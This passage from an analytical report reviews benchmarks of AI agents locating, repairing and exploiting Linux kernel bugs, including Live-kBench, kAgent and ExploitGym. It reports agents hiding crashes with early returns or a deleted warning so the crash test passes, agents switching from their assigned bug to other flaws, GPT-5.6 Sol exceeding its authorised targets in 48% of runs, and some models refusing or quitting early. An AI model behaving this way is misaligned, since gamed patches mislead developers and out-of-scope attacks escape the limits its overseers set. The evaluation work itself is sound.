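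CoHiKer was also tested on application code, using a version adapted to the Python projects of SWE-bench Lite and the same model. It ranked the right file first for 73.4% of those bugs, compared with 55.2% of kernel bugs, and the right function first for 54.4%, compared with 32.9%. Codebase size alone may not explain the gap, because the bug reports also differ. A SWE-bench report is a person's description of the problem.

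### Scoring the files an agent edits

An agent that repairs a bug produces a patch, not a ranked list. Huang and colleagues therefore score localization on Live-kBench by intersection over union (IoU). If *F* is the set of files the developer changed and *E* the set the agent edited, the score is the number of files in both sets divided by the number in either:

IoU = |*F* ∩ *E*| / |*F* ∪ *E*|

Suppose the developer's fix changes files A and B, and the agent edits A and C. One file is in both sets and three are in at least one, so the score is 1/3. The agent would have scored 1/2 for editing only A, and 2/3 for editing all three. Missed files and unnecessary edits both lower the score, and so does a good repair made in different files from the developer's.

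| mini-SWE-agent with | File IoU | Function IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.7% | 33.6% |

These scores are averages over 534 bugs, with a spending limit of $5.60 per bug. Partial matches count, so Claude Opus 4.5's file score of 69% may differ from the share of bugs for which it found the right file. The two figures are probably close, because most kernel fixes change a single file.

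The choice of tools made little difference to how well agents found the relevant code. With Gemini 3 Pro and no spending limit, mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell, scored 64.4% for locating files, and SWE-agent, which also has a dedicated search tool, scored 65.9%. Testing patches on a running kernel helps agents stop more crashes, but it barely changed either of mini-SWE-agent's location scores. The agents apparently used the test feedback to revise their patches and seldom to look elsewhere in the code.

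### What happens when the agent knows the right files

Huang and colleagues tested whether finding the right files is the main obstacle by giving mini-SWE-agent, running Gemini 3 Pro, the names of the files the developer had changed. If finding them were the main obstacle, the agent should repair far more bugs with this information. The results are averages over three runs.

| | Agent finds the files | Agent is told the files |
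|---|---|---|
| Crash resolution rate | 75.0% | 69.4% |
| Equivalent patch rate | 15.3% | 17.2% |

Across 534 bugs, that is about 30 fewer crashes stopped and ten more patches that match the developer's. This is probably because an agent left to itself sometimes suppresses a crash where it appears, for example by returning early from the failing function. An agent that knows the fault is in another file is more likely to attempt a real repair there, which is harder and may leave the crash in place. Huang and colleagues also interpret the result as a sign of less suppression. The fall in the crash resolution rate may therefore be partly an improvement, though the gain in equivalent patches is small enough that some of it could be chance.

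Giving the agent the file names helped less than a rough calculation would predict. Without them, its file score was about 64%, so suppose it was already editing the right files for 64% of the bugs. All its equivalent patches would have come from that group, a success rate of about 24%. The names should then have led it to the right files for the other 36%, or some 190 bugs. If those had been equally easy to repair, the agent would have gained about 45 equivalent patches, but it gained only ten. The bugs that agents fail to locate seem to be harder to repair even when the agent is told which file to edit.

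Huang and colleagues describe this as a test of perfect localization, but the agent was told only which files were relevant. A kernel file contains about 55 functions on average, according to CoHiKer's developers, and agents are much worse at finding the right function than the right file. Naming the functions as well might have helped more.

Still, agents have improved since 2024, when the file names raised GPT-4 Turbo's total from 2 bugs to 15. They now find most of the files themselves, and more often fail because they write the wrong change. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same in applications in *Coherence Collapse*. They examined failed attempts by GPT-5 and four other capable models on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of Python tasks. With two common scaffolds, the agent had edited the right functions in 60% to 69% of the failures but still produced a wrong patch. In a few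 cases, it had written the developer's exact fix and later overwritten it.

That pattern did not hold on a benchmark that adds Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, where only 31% of GPT-5's failures with SWE-agent were of this kind. In most of the other failures, it had missed the relevant files or never read the relevant functions. Kim and colleagues did not test C, so it is unclear which pattern the kernel would follow.

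*Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) takes the opposite view, that localization is the primary bottleneck for programming agents. It argues that agents do well largely because problem descriptions contain names that also appear in the code, and that they struggle without such clues. The kernel results support this for bugs whose reports don't name the faulty file. These bugs are a minority among crashes (35 of the 279 in KernelDiag's test and 49 of the 210 in CoHiKer's) but are more common among problems that users report, since the averages that Zhou and colleagues give imply that more than half of their 250 reports lack the name. An agent can therefore usually find the right file for a fuzzer crash, but will more often start in the wrong place when handling a user's complaint.

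## Can agents diagnose and repair a kernel crash?

Agents can now stop most kernel crashes, but they repair the underlying bug much less often. Claude Opus 4.5 has the best published result on Live-kBench, Huang and colleagues' collection of 534 recent Syzbot bugs. It stopped 396 of the crashes (74.2%), but only 106 of its patches (19.9%) matched the developer's fix. The number of bugs it repaired lies somewhere between those two figures.

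In 2024, the best model stopped about 5% of crashes, even when researchers gave it the right files. It wrote its patches without seeing whether they worked. kAgent, first released as CrashFixer in 2025, tests each patch and uses the result to write the next one.

### How kAgent works on a crash

A kernel developer who receives a crash report guesses at the cause, changes the code, rebuilds the kernel and runs the trigger program again. If the kernel still crashes, the developer reads the logs and makes a better guess. Mathai and colleagues (2026) first tried giving a model the raw crash report and asking for a fix. When those attempts failed, they built kAgent to follow the developer's routine.

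kAgent has less freedom than the agents in earlier sections. A program fixes the order of the steps, and the model does the work within each one. In the main experiments, kAgent also receives the files that the developer changed, so it doesn't have to search for them.

1. **Read the evidence.** The model receives the crash report, the source files and a short list of the functions that the kernel called before it crashed.
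2. **Form hypotheses.** It writes several explanations in plain English, each with a cause and a plan for a fix. It then scores them on whether the function calls support them, whether they refer to code that is actually in the files, and whether the supposed cause would come before the crash.
3. **Draft patches.** For the best hypothesis, it writes several patches as lists of snippets to replace, because the standard patch format is sensitive to small errors in line numbers. kAgent discards any patch that does not compile, and the model picks the one that best carries out its plan.
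4. **Rerun the crash.** kAgent builds the patched kernel and runs the trigger program on it.
5. **Refine.** If the kernel still crashes, the model starts another round with a record of what it has already tried.

A trajectory is a sequence of up to four rounds. kAgent runs four trajectories from the same starting point, so it can test up to 16 patches per bug.

One of kAgent's successes was fixing the arithmetic error in the driver for Wacom drawing tablets. The driver calculates the length of a tablet's data packets and reserves a buffer to match. Syzkaller had imitated a tablet for which this length was zero, which a later calculation could not handle. kAgent identified the zero as the likely cause and, in its third round, wrote a patch that checks for it and returns an error before reserving the buffer. Developers on the kernel mailing list were discussing the bug at the same time and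 reached the same diagnosis. Their proposed fix makes the check in a different function and returns a different error code. The bug was still open when kAgent worked on it, so the fix can't have been in the model's training data.

### What each part of kAgent contributes

Mathai and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on kBenchSyz, the 279 Syzbot bugs from the 2024 study. The table covers the 117 bugs with the smallest source files, and each row adds one change to the row above. kAgent used an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in all but the last two rows.

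| Version | Average crashes stopped, out of 117 | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ten patches without feedback (2024 method) | 10 | |
| Edit, compile and test in a loop | 42 | 42–42 |
| Write a hypothesis before the patch | 46.3 | 39–51 |
| Choose among several hypotheses | 48.3 | 47–49 |
| Four separate trajectories instead of one branching search | 54.7 | 51–57 |
| Choose the patch that best fits the hypothesis | 58.3 | 57–59 |
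| Later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3 | 60–64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.7 | 74–79 |

The test loop made by far the biggest difference. Some of that difference may come from the new patch format, because GPT-4 Turbo often failed to produce a valid patch in the 2024 study.

The benefit of writing a hypothesis first is less certain. Agents that did so fixed about four more bugs on average, but one of the three runs did worse than the plain loop. All the refinements together led to 16 more fixes, well outside the variation between runs. Separate trajectories probably help because starting fresh discards bad early edits that would otherwise affect every later step.

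Replacing the model with Gemini 2.5 Pro led to 18 more bugs being solved, a larger gain than from all of those refinements combined. Gemini 2.5 Pro also needed more than one round for only a third of the bugs it solved, compared with about half for the early Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Mathai and colleagues tested the list of function calls separately from these runs, on the 255 bugs for which they could record the calls. The list raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's total from 162 to 177. Nearly all of the gain came from bugs with large source files, where knowing which functions ran is most useful.

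However, the list included every function that the developer changed for only 127 of the 255 bugs. Yet kAgent's prompt tells the model that the listed functions "definitely" contain the buggy code, and that any hypothesis about other functions is very likely wrong. For the other 128 bugs, this is at least partly false and could steer the model away from the buggy code. Mathai and colleagues do not report a test without this instruction.

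With Gemini 2.5 Pro and the right files, kAgent stopped about 65% of the crashes in kBenchSyz. Mathai and colleagues report 54.5% for a version that has to pick the files itself from the crash report, but this may be too high. The figure includes 142 repairs of bugs with single-file fixes. The right file was among kAgent's top seven guesses for only 142 of those bugs, so kAgent would have had to repair every bug whose file it found. When it received the right file for the same group of bugs, it repaired only 143 of 207, or 69%. At that rate, finding 142 files would lead to about 98 repairs, and the overall figure would be closer to 39%.

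The routine is also expensive. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cost $21.62 per bug on the smaller files, nearly four times the $5.60 limit that Huang and colleagues later set for simpler agents.

### A close look at 79 patches

A patch that stops a crash may still be wrong, so Mathai and colleagues manually compared 79 crash-stopping patches from kAgent with the developers' fixes. All 79 came from one run of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the smaller files.

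They judged 26 of the patches (33%) equivalent in meaning to the developer's fix. Another 12 (15%) addressed the right cause but had faults. One of these was for a crash in the EROFS file system, caused by a symbolic link with a negative length. The developer added one condition to an existing check. kAgent added two new checks and different error codes, and left out a step the kernel needs to handle such a link. A developer would have to rewrite this patch, but could learn the cause of the crash from it.

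The remaining 41 of kAgent's apparent successes in this run (52%) were failures, because the patches stopped the crash by removing or changing something the kernel was supposed to do.

### Results on newer bugs

All the fixes in kBenchSyz were public before the knowledge cutoffs of recent models. Live-kBench has newer bugs, fixed between June 2024 and December 2025, and a program collects more from Syzbot every week. The first 534 bugs come from 70 parts of the kernel. The developers' fixes change about 17 lines on average, and half of them arrived within 11 days of the report.

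Unlike kAgent in its main experiments, the agents have to find the files to change themselves.

| Scaffold and model | Spending limit per bug | Crash resolution rate | Equivalent patch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Flash | $5.60 | 48.6% | 8.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | $5.60 | 70.2% | 14.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.60 | 74.2% | 19.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | none | 75.0% | 15.3% |
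| SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | none | 72.5% | 15.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3 Pro | none | 72.9% | 14.7% |

The choice of scaffold hardly matters here. SWE-agent stopped the fewest crashes of the three scaffolds but matched the developer most often, both by small margins. The model matters much more, as the gap between the two Gemini models shows. Claude Opus 4.5's exact score is less certain because it comes from a single run, while the Gemini scores are averages over three.

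Even kAgent's kernel-specific routine gave no advantage on these bugs. Its creators tested it on Live-kBench with Gemini 3 Pro and told it which files to change. It stopped 68.8% of the crashes and matched the kernel developer's fix on 16.5%. Under the same conditions, mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell, scored 69.4% and 17.2%. kAgent's fixed steps may have made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

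### Between 106 and 396 repairs

Claude Opus 4.5 repaired at most 396 bugs, because a valid patch has to stop the crash and only 396 of its patches did. It almost certainly repaired at least 106, because that many patches had the same structure and logic as the developer's fix. The other 290 may be valid repairs that differ from the developer's, like the one for the Wacom driver, or they may stop the crash without fixing its cause.

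Both limits are approximate, because the crash test sometimes rejects a good patch, and the language model that compares patches wrongly accepts some and wrongly rejects others.

The inspection of kAgent's patches suggests a narrower range. Between 33% and 48% of the patches that stopped a crash were valid, depending on how many of the 12 faulty ones would be acceptable. If the same shares held for Claude Opus 4.5's 396 bugs, it would have validly repaired about 130 to 190 of them, or 24% to 36% of the benchmark. This is a rough guess because kAgent used an older model and was tested on easier bugs.

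Human developers also often fail to match the final fix on their first attempt. Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash-to-Patch*, reconstructed the history of 6,946 fixed Syzbot bugs and found 1,099 for which developers had posted more than one version of the patch. Reviewers or the developers had found correctness problems in about a quarter of these cases and incomplete fixes in about a sixth. The most common reason for a new version, however, was to revise the commit message, which doesn't affect how the kernel runs.

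### Feedback stops more crashes but does not improve the match

Huang and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent with and without `run_kernel` to see what the feedback contributes. The figures are averages over three runs with Gemini 3 Pro and no spending limit.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Crash resolution rate | 58.1% (310 bugs) | 75.0% (401 bugs) |
| Equivalent patch rate | 15.0% (80 bugs) | 15.3% (82 bugs) |

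With feedback, agents stopped about 90 more crashes but produced only one or two more patches equivalent to the developer's. Without feedback, about a quarter of the patches that stopped a crash were also equivalent. At that rate, the extra 90 would have included about 23 equivalent patches.

Some of the extra patches may be valid repairs that differ from the developer's. But `run_kernel` only shows the agent whether the crash is gone. An agent that suppresses the crash gets the same result as one that repairs the bug, and either can stop after seeing that result.

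Automated repair is less advanced for the kernel than for user space. In a survey of the kernel bug lifecycle, Zhang and colleagues attribute this more to a shortage of ways to validate patches than to an inability to write them. The feedback experiment partly supports their view, since agents could already test for the crash but had no test of whether the kernel still worked correctly. The experiment doesn't show that agents would write good patches if they had such a test.

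### How a patch can hide a crash

The imaginary network driver from the first section crashes because its timer writes to a session's memory after the driver has released it. The proper repair makes sure that the timer has stopped before the memory is released. At least three kinds of bad patch would also stop the crash:

- **An early return:** the timer's function exits before it touches the session. Nothing writes to the freed memory any more, but connections no longer time out.
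- **A silenced error:** the patch removes the check that reports the problem and leaves the problem in place. kAgent did this when it deleted a kernel warning.
- **An incoherent hotfix:** the patch makes a local change that conflicts with how the rest of the code works. For example, the driver might never release the session's memory. The timer's write would then be legal, but every closed connection would use up a little more memory until the machine ran out.

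The trigger program would not expose any of these problems. It makes three system calls and waits for a crash, so it never checks whether a connection times out or runs long enough to exhaust the memory. Zhang and colleagues warn that a bad kernel patch can also silently corrupt data or cause a deadlock, in which parts of the kernel wait for each other forever.

Kernel bugs are rarely fixed at the point of the crash, though it is tempting to edit the code there because the crash report names it. Bai and colleagues could compare the crash location with the fix for 4,986 bugs. Most fixes were in the same file as the crash, but only 3.1% were in the same function. In 183 cases, the developer had to change a different part of the kernel altogether. A patch that only makes the crashing function return early is therefore suspect.

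Huang and colleagues choose their words accordingly in a summary for general readers, where they write that agents can "suppress" about 74% of crashes.

### Crashes that no attempt stopped

Gemini 3 Pro stopped 482 of the 534 crashes at least once in ten attempts. The other 52 included partial repairs and bugs whose trigger program then crashed the kernel in another way.

An agent can finish a partial repair with more work. But if its patch is correct and the trigger program then hits a second bug, the agent sees another crash and may abandon the patch. Even if it keeps the patch, the benchmark records a failure. Better models would raise the score in these cases only by also repairing bugs outside the task, but a check that compared the new crash with the old one could credit the original repair.

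More attempts also produce patches equivalent to the developer's for more bugs. The first attempt matched the developer's fix on 75 bugs, and at least one of ten attempts did so on 155. But the agent has no copy of that fix, and the crash test passes both good and bad patches, so a developer would have to read the candidates to find the right one.

An experienced human may need many tests to find even a tiny fix. *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* (Prakash, 2026) reports that Torvalds, with help from AI, booted the kernel 18 times before finding a one-line fix. By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro called `run_kernel` fewer than two times per attempt. Agents may well be giving up on diagnosis too early, though one case is weak evidence about the average bug.

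### Can a language model judge whether two patches match?

Checking thousands of patches by hand would take too long, so Huang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash. They gave it the agent's patch, the developer's patch and the commit message, and had it vote nine times on whether the two patches were equivalent. To be equivalent, the patches must have exactly the same structure and logic, though variable names may differ. At least five of the nine votes must be for equivalence.

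To test this judge, they used the 79 kAgent patches that Mathai and colleagues had labelled by hand.

| | Judge: equivalent | Judge: different |
|---|---|---|
| Human: equivalent | 20 | 5 |
| Human: different | 3 | 51 |

The judge agreed with the human labels on 71 of the 79 patches, or 89.9%. This figure overstates how well the judge did, because the humans labeled most of the patches different from the developer's. A judge that always answered "different" would have agreed on 54, or 68%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is about 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

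The judge's false positives and false negatives partly cancel out in the overall rate. It found 23 equivalent patches where the humans had found 25. If it makes mistakes at the same rates on the patches by Claude Opus 4.5 that stopped a crash, about 113 of those patches are equivalent, rather than the 106 it counted. Its verdict on any single patch is less reliable, since three of its 23 positive verdicts were wrong.

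The judge's 90% agreement with humans warrants some caution. Huang and colleagues tried four models as judges and chose the one that did best on these same 79 patches, which slightly inflates its score. The effect is small, since the other three agreed with the humans on 68 or 69 patches. The labelled patches also came from one agent and from fairly short source files, and the judge may do worse on long patches. The judge is a Gemini model and could have been biased toward patches by Gemini agents, but Claude got the highest score.

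### Do agents do better on bugs they might remember?

Developers fixed 218 of the Live-kBench bugs by the end of January 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff, and 316 afterwards. Huang and colleagues report that the equivalent patch rate is up to 25% higher on the first group, which they take as a sign that models may have seen the fixes in training.

The 25% is a relative figure. Within ten attempts, the agent matched the developer on 33.0% of the older bugs and 26.3% of the newer ones, a difference of 6.8 percentage points, or about a quarter of 26.3%. On the first attempt, the difference was only 2.6 points.

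A two-proportion test estimates how often a difference this large would arise by chance if the age of the bug made no difference. It divides the observed difference by its standard error:

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates for the two groups, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of bugs, and *p* is the success rate for the two groups combined. For the first attempt, *p* is 75/534, or 14.0%. The standard error is then 3.1 points, and z is 2.6/3.1, or about 0.86. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

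| | Fixed before cutoff (218 bugs) | Fixed after cutoff (316 bugs) | z | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent patch, first attempt | 34 (15.6%) | 41 (13.0%) | 0.86 | 39% |
| Equivalent patch, within ten attempts | 72 (33.0%) | 83 (26.3%) | 1.69 | 9% |
| Crash stopped, first attempt | 171 (78.4%) | 228 (72.2%) | 1.64 | 10% |
| Crash stopped, within ten attempts | 201 (92.2%) | 281 (88.9%) | 1.26 | 21% |

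None of the four differences is significant. All four are in the same direction, but they come from the same bugs and overlapping attempts, so they aren't independent evidence.

Huang and colleagues also report the average over all ten attempts, which is steadier than a single attempt: 16.7% for the older bugs and 13.6% for the newer ones. An exact test of this difference would need the results for each bug, but the published figures show that z is at most about 1.5, below the usual threshold for significance. That maximum assumes the smallest possible standard error, which occurs if the agent was equally successful on every bug it ever matched within each group.

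These results don't rule out memorisation. The 95% confidence interval for the ten-attempt difference runs from about 1 point in favour of the newer bugs to 15 points in favour of the older ones, and an advantage near the top of that range would be serious. K-Repro's cutoff test was similarly inconclusive. Researchers would need about 2,800 bugs on each side of the cutoff to reliably detect a true difference of 2.6 points. Collecting that many new bugs would take more than eight years at the current rate of 28 fixed bugs a month.

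Even a significant difference between results on older and newer bugs would not prove that a model remembered particular fixes. The older bugs could be easier, or the kernel could have changed in ways that make the model's general knowledge of it less useful for newer bugs.

Gemini 3 Pro's results on the newer bugs are the better guide to how it would handle a crash that has only just appeared. On those bugs, it produced equivalent patches on the first attempt 13.0% of the time. There is no matching figure for Claude Opus 4.5. Its training cutoff is four months later than Gemini's, so its 19.9% rate is based on a set with even more bugs whose fixes it might have seen.

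### Newer models and real patches

DAPLab's *Live Kernel Crash Resolution* (2026), the benchmark's public page, was updated in February 2026 but does not give results for newer models. It refers readers to the paper by Huang and colleagues for current results. The published scores therefore stop at models from late 2025, and today's models may well do better.

According to the same page, the patch should not break "the validation suite", but the check that Huang and colleagues describe only reruns the trigger program.

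In slides for the 2025 Linux Plumbers Conference (LPC), Syzbot's developers planned to try AI-written patches in 2026 if the patches were accurate enough. The system was running by February. *syzkaller AI agentic framework and MCP server* (Vyukov, 2026) describes a framework in which agents can browse and edit the kernel source, build kernels and run trigger programs. It has one workflow for writing fixes.

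*Automating Kernel Bug Fixes* (Nogikh, 2026) describes how people check these patches before they reach the kernel's public mailing lists. Each patch first goes to a separate list, where reviewers comment in ordinary language. The agent answers their questions and writes new versions. A reviewer who approves a patch adds their own sign-off and so takes responsibility for it.

By early August 2026, kernel developers had merged nine of the agent's patches and approved four more. Syzbot makes about 1,500 new findings a year, so this is a very small contribution. Nogikh does not say how many patches reviewers rejected, so there is no success rate to compare with Live-kBench's. But each of the nine merged patches passed human review without having to resemble an existing fix.

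## How large is the gap between kernel and application tasks?

The size of the gap depends on the model. In the best available comparison, Claude Mythos Preview turned 20.6% of user-space bugs and 6.2% of kernel bugs into working exploits, while GPT-5.5 exploited 13.7% and 11.4%, respectively. Other pairs of published scores make the gap look far larger, or make kernel work look easier, because the tests differ in more than the type of software.

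A fair measurement of the gap needs the same agents, kind of task, time limit and definition of success in both domains. The bugs should also be about equally hard apart from where they occur, which is the most difficult condition to meet. Existing repair scores use different definitions of success. On Live-kBench, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74% of crashes and matched 20% of the developers' fixes, but SWE-bench runs hidden tests of behaviour, so it has no equivalent of either figure.

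### What ExploitGym tests

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to meeting these conditions. Its benchmark contains 898 known vulnerabilities that developers have fixed. Of these, 520 are in user-space programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 are in Chrome's JavaScript engine V8, and 193 are in the Linux kernel. V8 also runs in user space, but Wang and colleagues count it separately.

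For each case, the agent receives the source code, the compiled program or kernel, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. The agent starts where K-Repro stops, with an input that causes a crash, and must turn that crash into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. Every agent gets two hours, four processor cores and eight gigabytes of memory. It can install ordinary software packages but cannot search the web.

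The agent works in one container and attacks a target in another. For kernel cases, the target is a virtual machine. Each target holds a flag, a freshly generated secret string that an ordinary user of that target cannot read. The agent proves success by submitting the flag, and it can request a clean copy of the target if an attempt damages it.

A captured flag doesn't prove that the agent used the bug it was given, since old software usually has other flaws. A second agent, the judge, reads the record of each successful attempt and rejects those that used a different bug or copied a public exploit. The judge accepted 120 of GPT-5.5's 210 captured flags and 157 of Mythos Preview's 226. When Wang and colleagues read the rejected attempts, they found that the agent had usually noticed a more useful flaw near the given one and switched to it. In a few cases it had decided that the given bug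 was useless and looked for a new one.

The judges seem reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 58 attempts by hand. A judge running GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and one running Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, wrongly accepting two of the 28 attempts that had used another bug. Both judges assessed most models, and people settled their disagreements, but Anthropic ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 and used only the Claude judge. At that judge's error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, too few to change the overall result.

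### From counts to rates

Wang and colleagues report the number of successes in each domain. Those counts make the gap between kernel and user-space tasks look larger than it is, because the benchmark has 2.7 times as many user-space cases as kernel cases. The table also gives the success rates, all measured with standard security defences switched off.

| Model | User space (520 cases) | V8 (185 cases) | Kernel (193 cases) |
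|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (20.6%) | 38 (20.5%) | 12 (6.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (13.7%) | 27 (14.6%) | 22 (11.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7.3%) | 15 (8.1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2.3%) | 2 (1.1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (1.9%) | 2 (1.1%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (0.8%) | 3 (1.6%) | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.8%) | 0 | 0 |

The three best models did as well on V8 as on other user-space programs, and worse only on the kernel. These rates support Wang and colleagues' claim that the kernel is the hardest target, but not their claim that V8 is substantially harder than user space.

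Mythos Preview's gap between user-space and kernel success rates is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 19. GPT-5.5's gap is about two points, and its interval runs from three points higher in the kernel to eight points higher in user space, so it may have no gap. GPT-5.4 solved user-space cases at 14 times its kernel rate. That ratio is based on a single kernel success and could easily have been 7 or 20, but the gap is real, because GPT-5.4 would have had about 14 kernel successes instead of one at its user-space rate.

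Luck probably doesn't explain why Mythos Preview has a large gap and GPT-5.5 a small one. Mythos Preview's odds of success on a kernel case are 0.26 times its odds on a user-space case, while for GPT-5.5 the ratio is 0.81. By a rough test, two ratios this far apart would arise by chance about once in 200 experiments.

Mythos Preview is clearly ahead in user space, but GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many kernel cases. That kernel lead is small enough that some of it could be luck. Wang and colleagues report that each model ran in its own company's scaffold and that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. But Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account of the same tests, that all models had identical prompts. Differences in setup could affect which model comes first. They matter less for the gap between one model's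 kernel and user-space results, because each model used the same scaffold in every domain.

### Why the kernel is harder to exploit

One reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that everything in the kernel draws on one shared pool of memory, so other processes keep changing its layout while the agent is trying to predict it. Their other reasons also apply to reproduction and repair: many kernel bugs are races, the kernel's behaviour varies with its version and configuration, and the kernel is hard to debug.

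These explanations are plausible, but ExploitGym does not test them separately, for instance by comparing races with other kernel bugs. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacles and did almost as well on the kernel as in user space. The gap therefore seems to depend more on which skills a model has acquired than on a fixed difficulty of kernel work.

Success also requires different things in user-space and kernel cases. In a user-space case the agent has to take over one program. In a kernel case it starts inside a heavily restricted process and has to gain the privileges of the kernel itself, which gives it more control but usually takes more steps. The two-hour limit may also be tighter for kernel cases because kernel builds are slow, but the agents received a compiled kernel, so only an agent that wanted a modified one would have lost time to this.

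### With defences switched on

Real systems have defences that make exploits harder to write. A common one places code and data at random addresses each time a program or kernel starts. The kernel tests can also restrict how much of the kernel an ordinary user's program can reach. Wang and colleagues reran every successful case with such defences in place.

| Successes, defences off → on | User space | V8 | Kernel |
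|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

The other four models had no successes left. Among these three, 12 of 35 kernel successes remained (34%), compared with 37 of 216 in user space (17%). This reverses the gap for GPT-5.5, which still solved 4.1% of all kernel cases but only 1.9% of user-space cases.

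That reversal is based on 18 successes and could be chance. The defences also differ between the domains, so the kernel's may have been easier to get past. The rates are minimums, because Wang and colleagues did not rerun the cases that failed the first time. Still, the results give no reason to think that defences protect the kernel better than they protect applications. Mythos Preview's 6.2% and GPT-5.5's 11.4% were measured on kernels with these protections off, so they may not reflect the danger to a real machine.

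### Are the bugs comparable?

Most of the user-space bugs were found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, while the kernel bugs come from Syzbot and from KernelCTF, whose entries are all known to be exploitable. A crash found by a fuzzer may be impossible to exploit, in which case no agent can succeed. Within V8, agents did better on bugs reported by people than on bugs found by a fuzzer, which suggests that the source matters.

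GPT-5.5 solved 71 user-space cases and 22 kernel cases. Nobody knows how many cases of each kind can be exploited, so its success rate on exploitable cases is unknown. This could distort the comparison between user-space and kernel tasks.

| Assumed share of cases that can be exploited | GPT-5.5's rate on those, user space | GPT-5.5's rate on those, kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 40% in user space, 80% in the kernel | 34% | 14% |
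| 60% in both | 23% | 19% |
| 80% in user space, 40% in the kernel | 17% | 28% |

Given the KernelCTF cases, the first row seems more likely than the last, so the measured two-point gap probably understates how much harder the kernel is for GPT-5.5. The true shares can't be very low overall, because agents exploited 239 of the 898 cases (27%) across all the models and some longer runs.

Memorized exploits could also help agents more in one domain than in the other. ExploitGym's judge may not detect when an agent partly remembers a published KernelCTF exploit. OpenAI had similar concerns about ExploitBench, a separate test of exploits for V8. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a perfect score on the standard ExploitBench and 39.0% on a new version built from bugs of the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new bugs may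 be harder or the scoring stricter, but drops this large make any score on old, public bugs suspect.

Each model had only one attempt per case, and a limit cut many attempts short. Wang and colleagues also ran two of the models for six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had 15 successes after two hours and 16 after six, while Mythos Preview went from 127 to 204 and was still improving. Mythos Preview's two-hour count was 30 below its total in the main test, so either luck has a considerable effect or the agent paces itself differently when it has more time. Wang and colleagues do not break down the six-hour results by domain, so it is unclear whether extra time would narrow the kernel gap.

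Refusals are a smaller problem. The researchers had special access that switched off the companies' safety filters, but models can still refuse tasks because of their training, and GPT-5.4 did so 36 times. Even if all 36 were kernel cases and GPT-5.4 would otherwise have solved them at its user-space rate, it would have gained only two or three successes, and its kernel rate would still be below 2%. Giving up early probably lowered some models' success rates more than refusals did. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after concluding that a bug could not be exploited, and Opus 4.7 spent an average of only 14 minutes per case. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any case, so its rates show what the model can do without those filters, not what a member of the public could get from it.

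### Scores since May 2026

Newer models do much better on ExploitGym as a whole. OpenAI's September announcement lists results for several of them. Two other figures come from *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, a June Neowin news report on a version of GPT-5.5 specialised for security work.

| Model | ExploitGym, all domains together |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, tested by Wang and colleagues | 13.4% |
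| GPT-5.5, tested by OpenAI | 25.95% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |

The first two rows give reason to be cautious about the rest. The same model scored almost twice as high when its developer tested it as it did in the original study. That 12.6-point difference is larger than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

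The companies have changed the test in several ways. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company ran ExploitGym on a faster connection than its customers have, and that at normal speed some runs would have exceeded the two-hour and six-hour limits. By August, OpenAI had replaced ExploitGym's original software with its own version in more secure environments, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). It had good reason to tighten security, because in a variant of ExploitGym designed to tempt agents away from their target, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets 48% of the time, though GPT-6 Astra never did.

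Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes another version, with a revised set of 869 cases, 186 of them in the kernel, in which each model judges its own exploits. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic tested it with the safeguards off.

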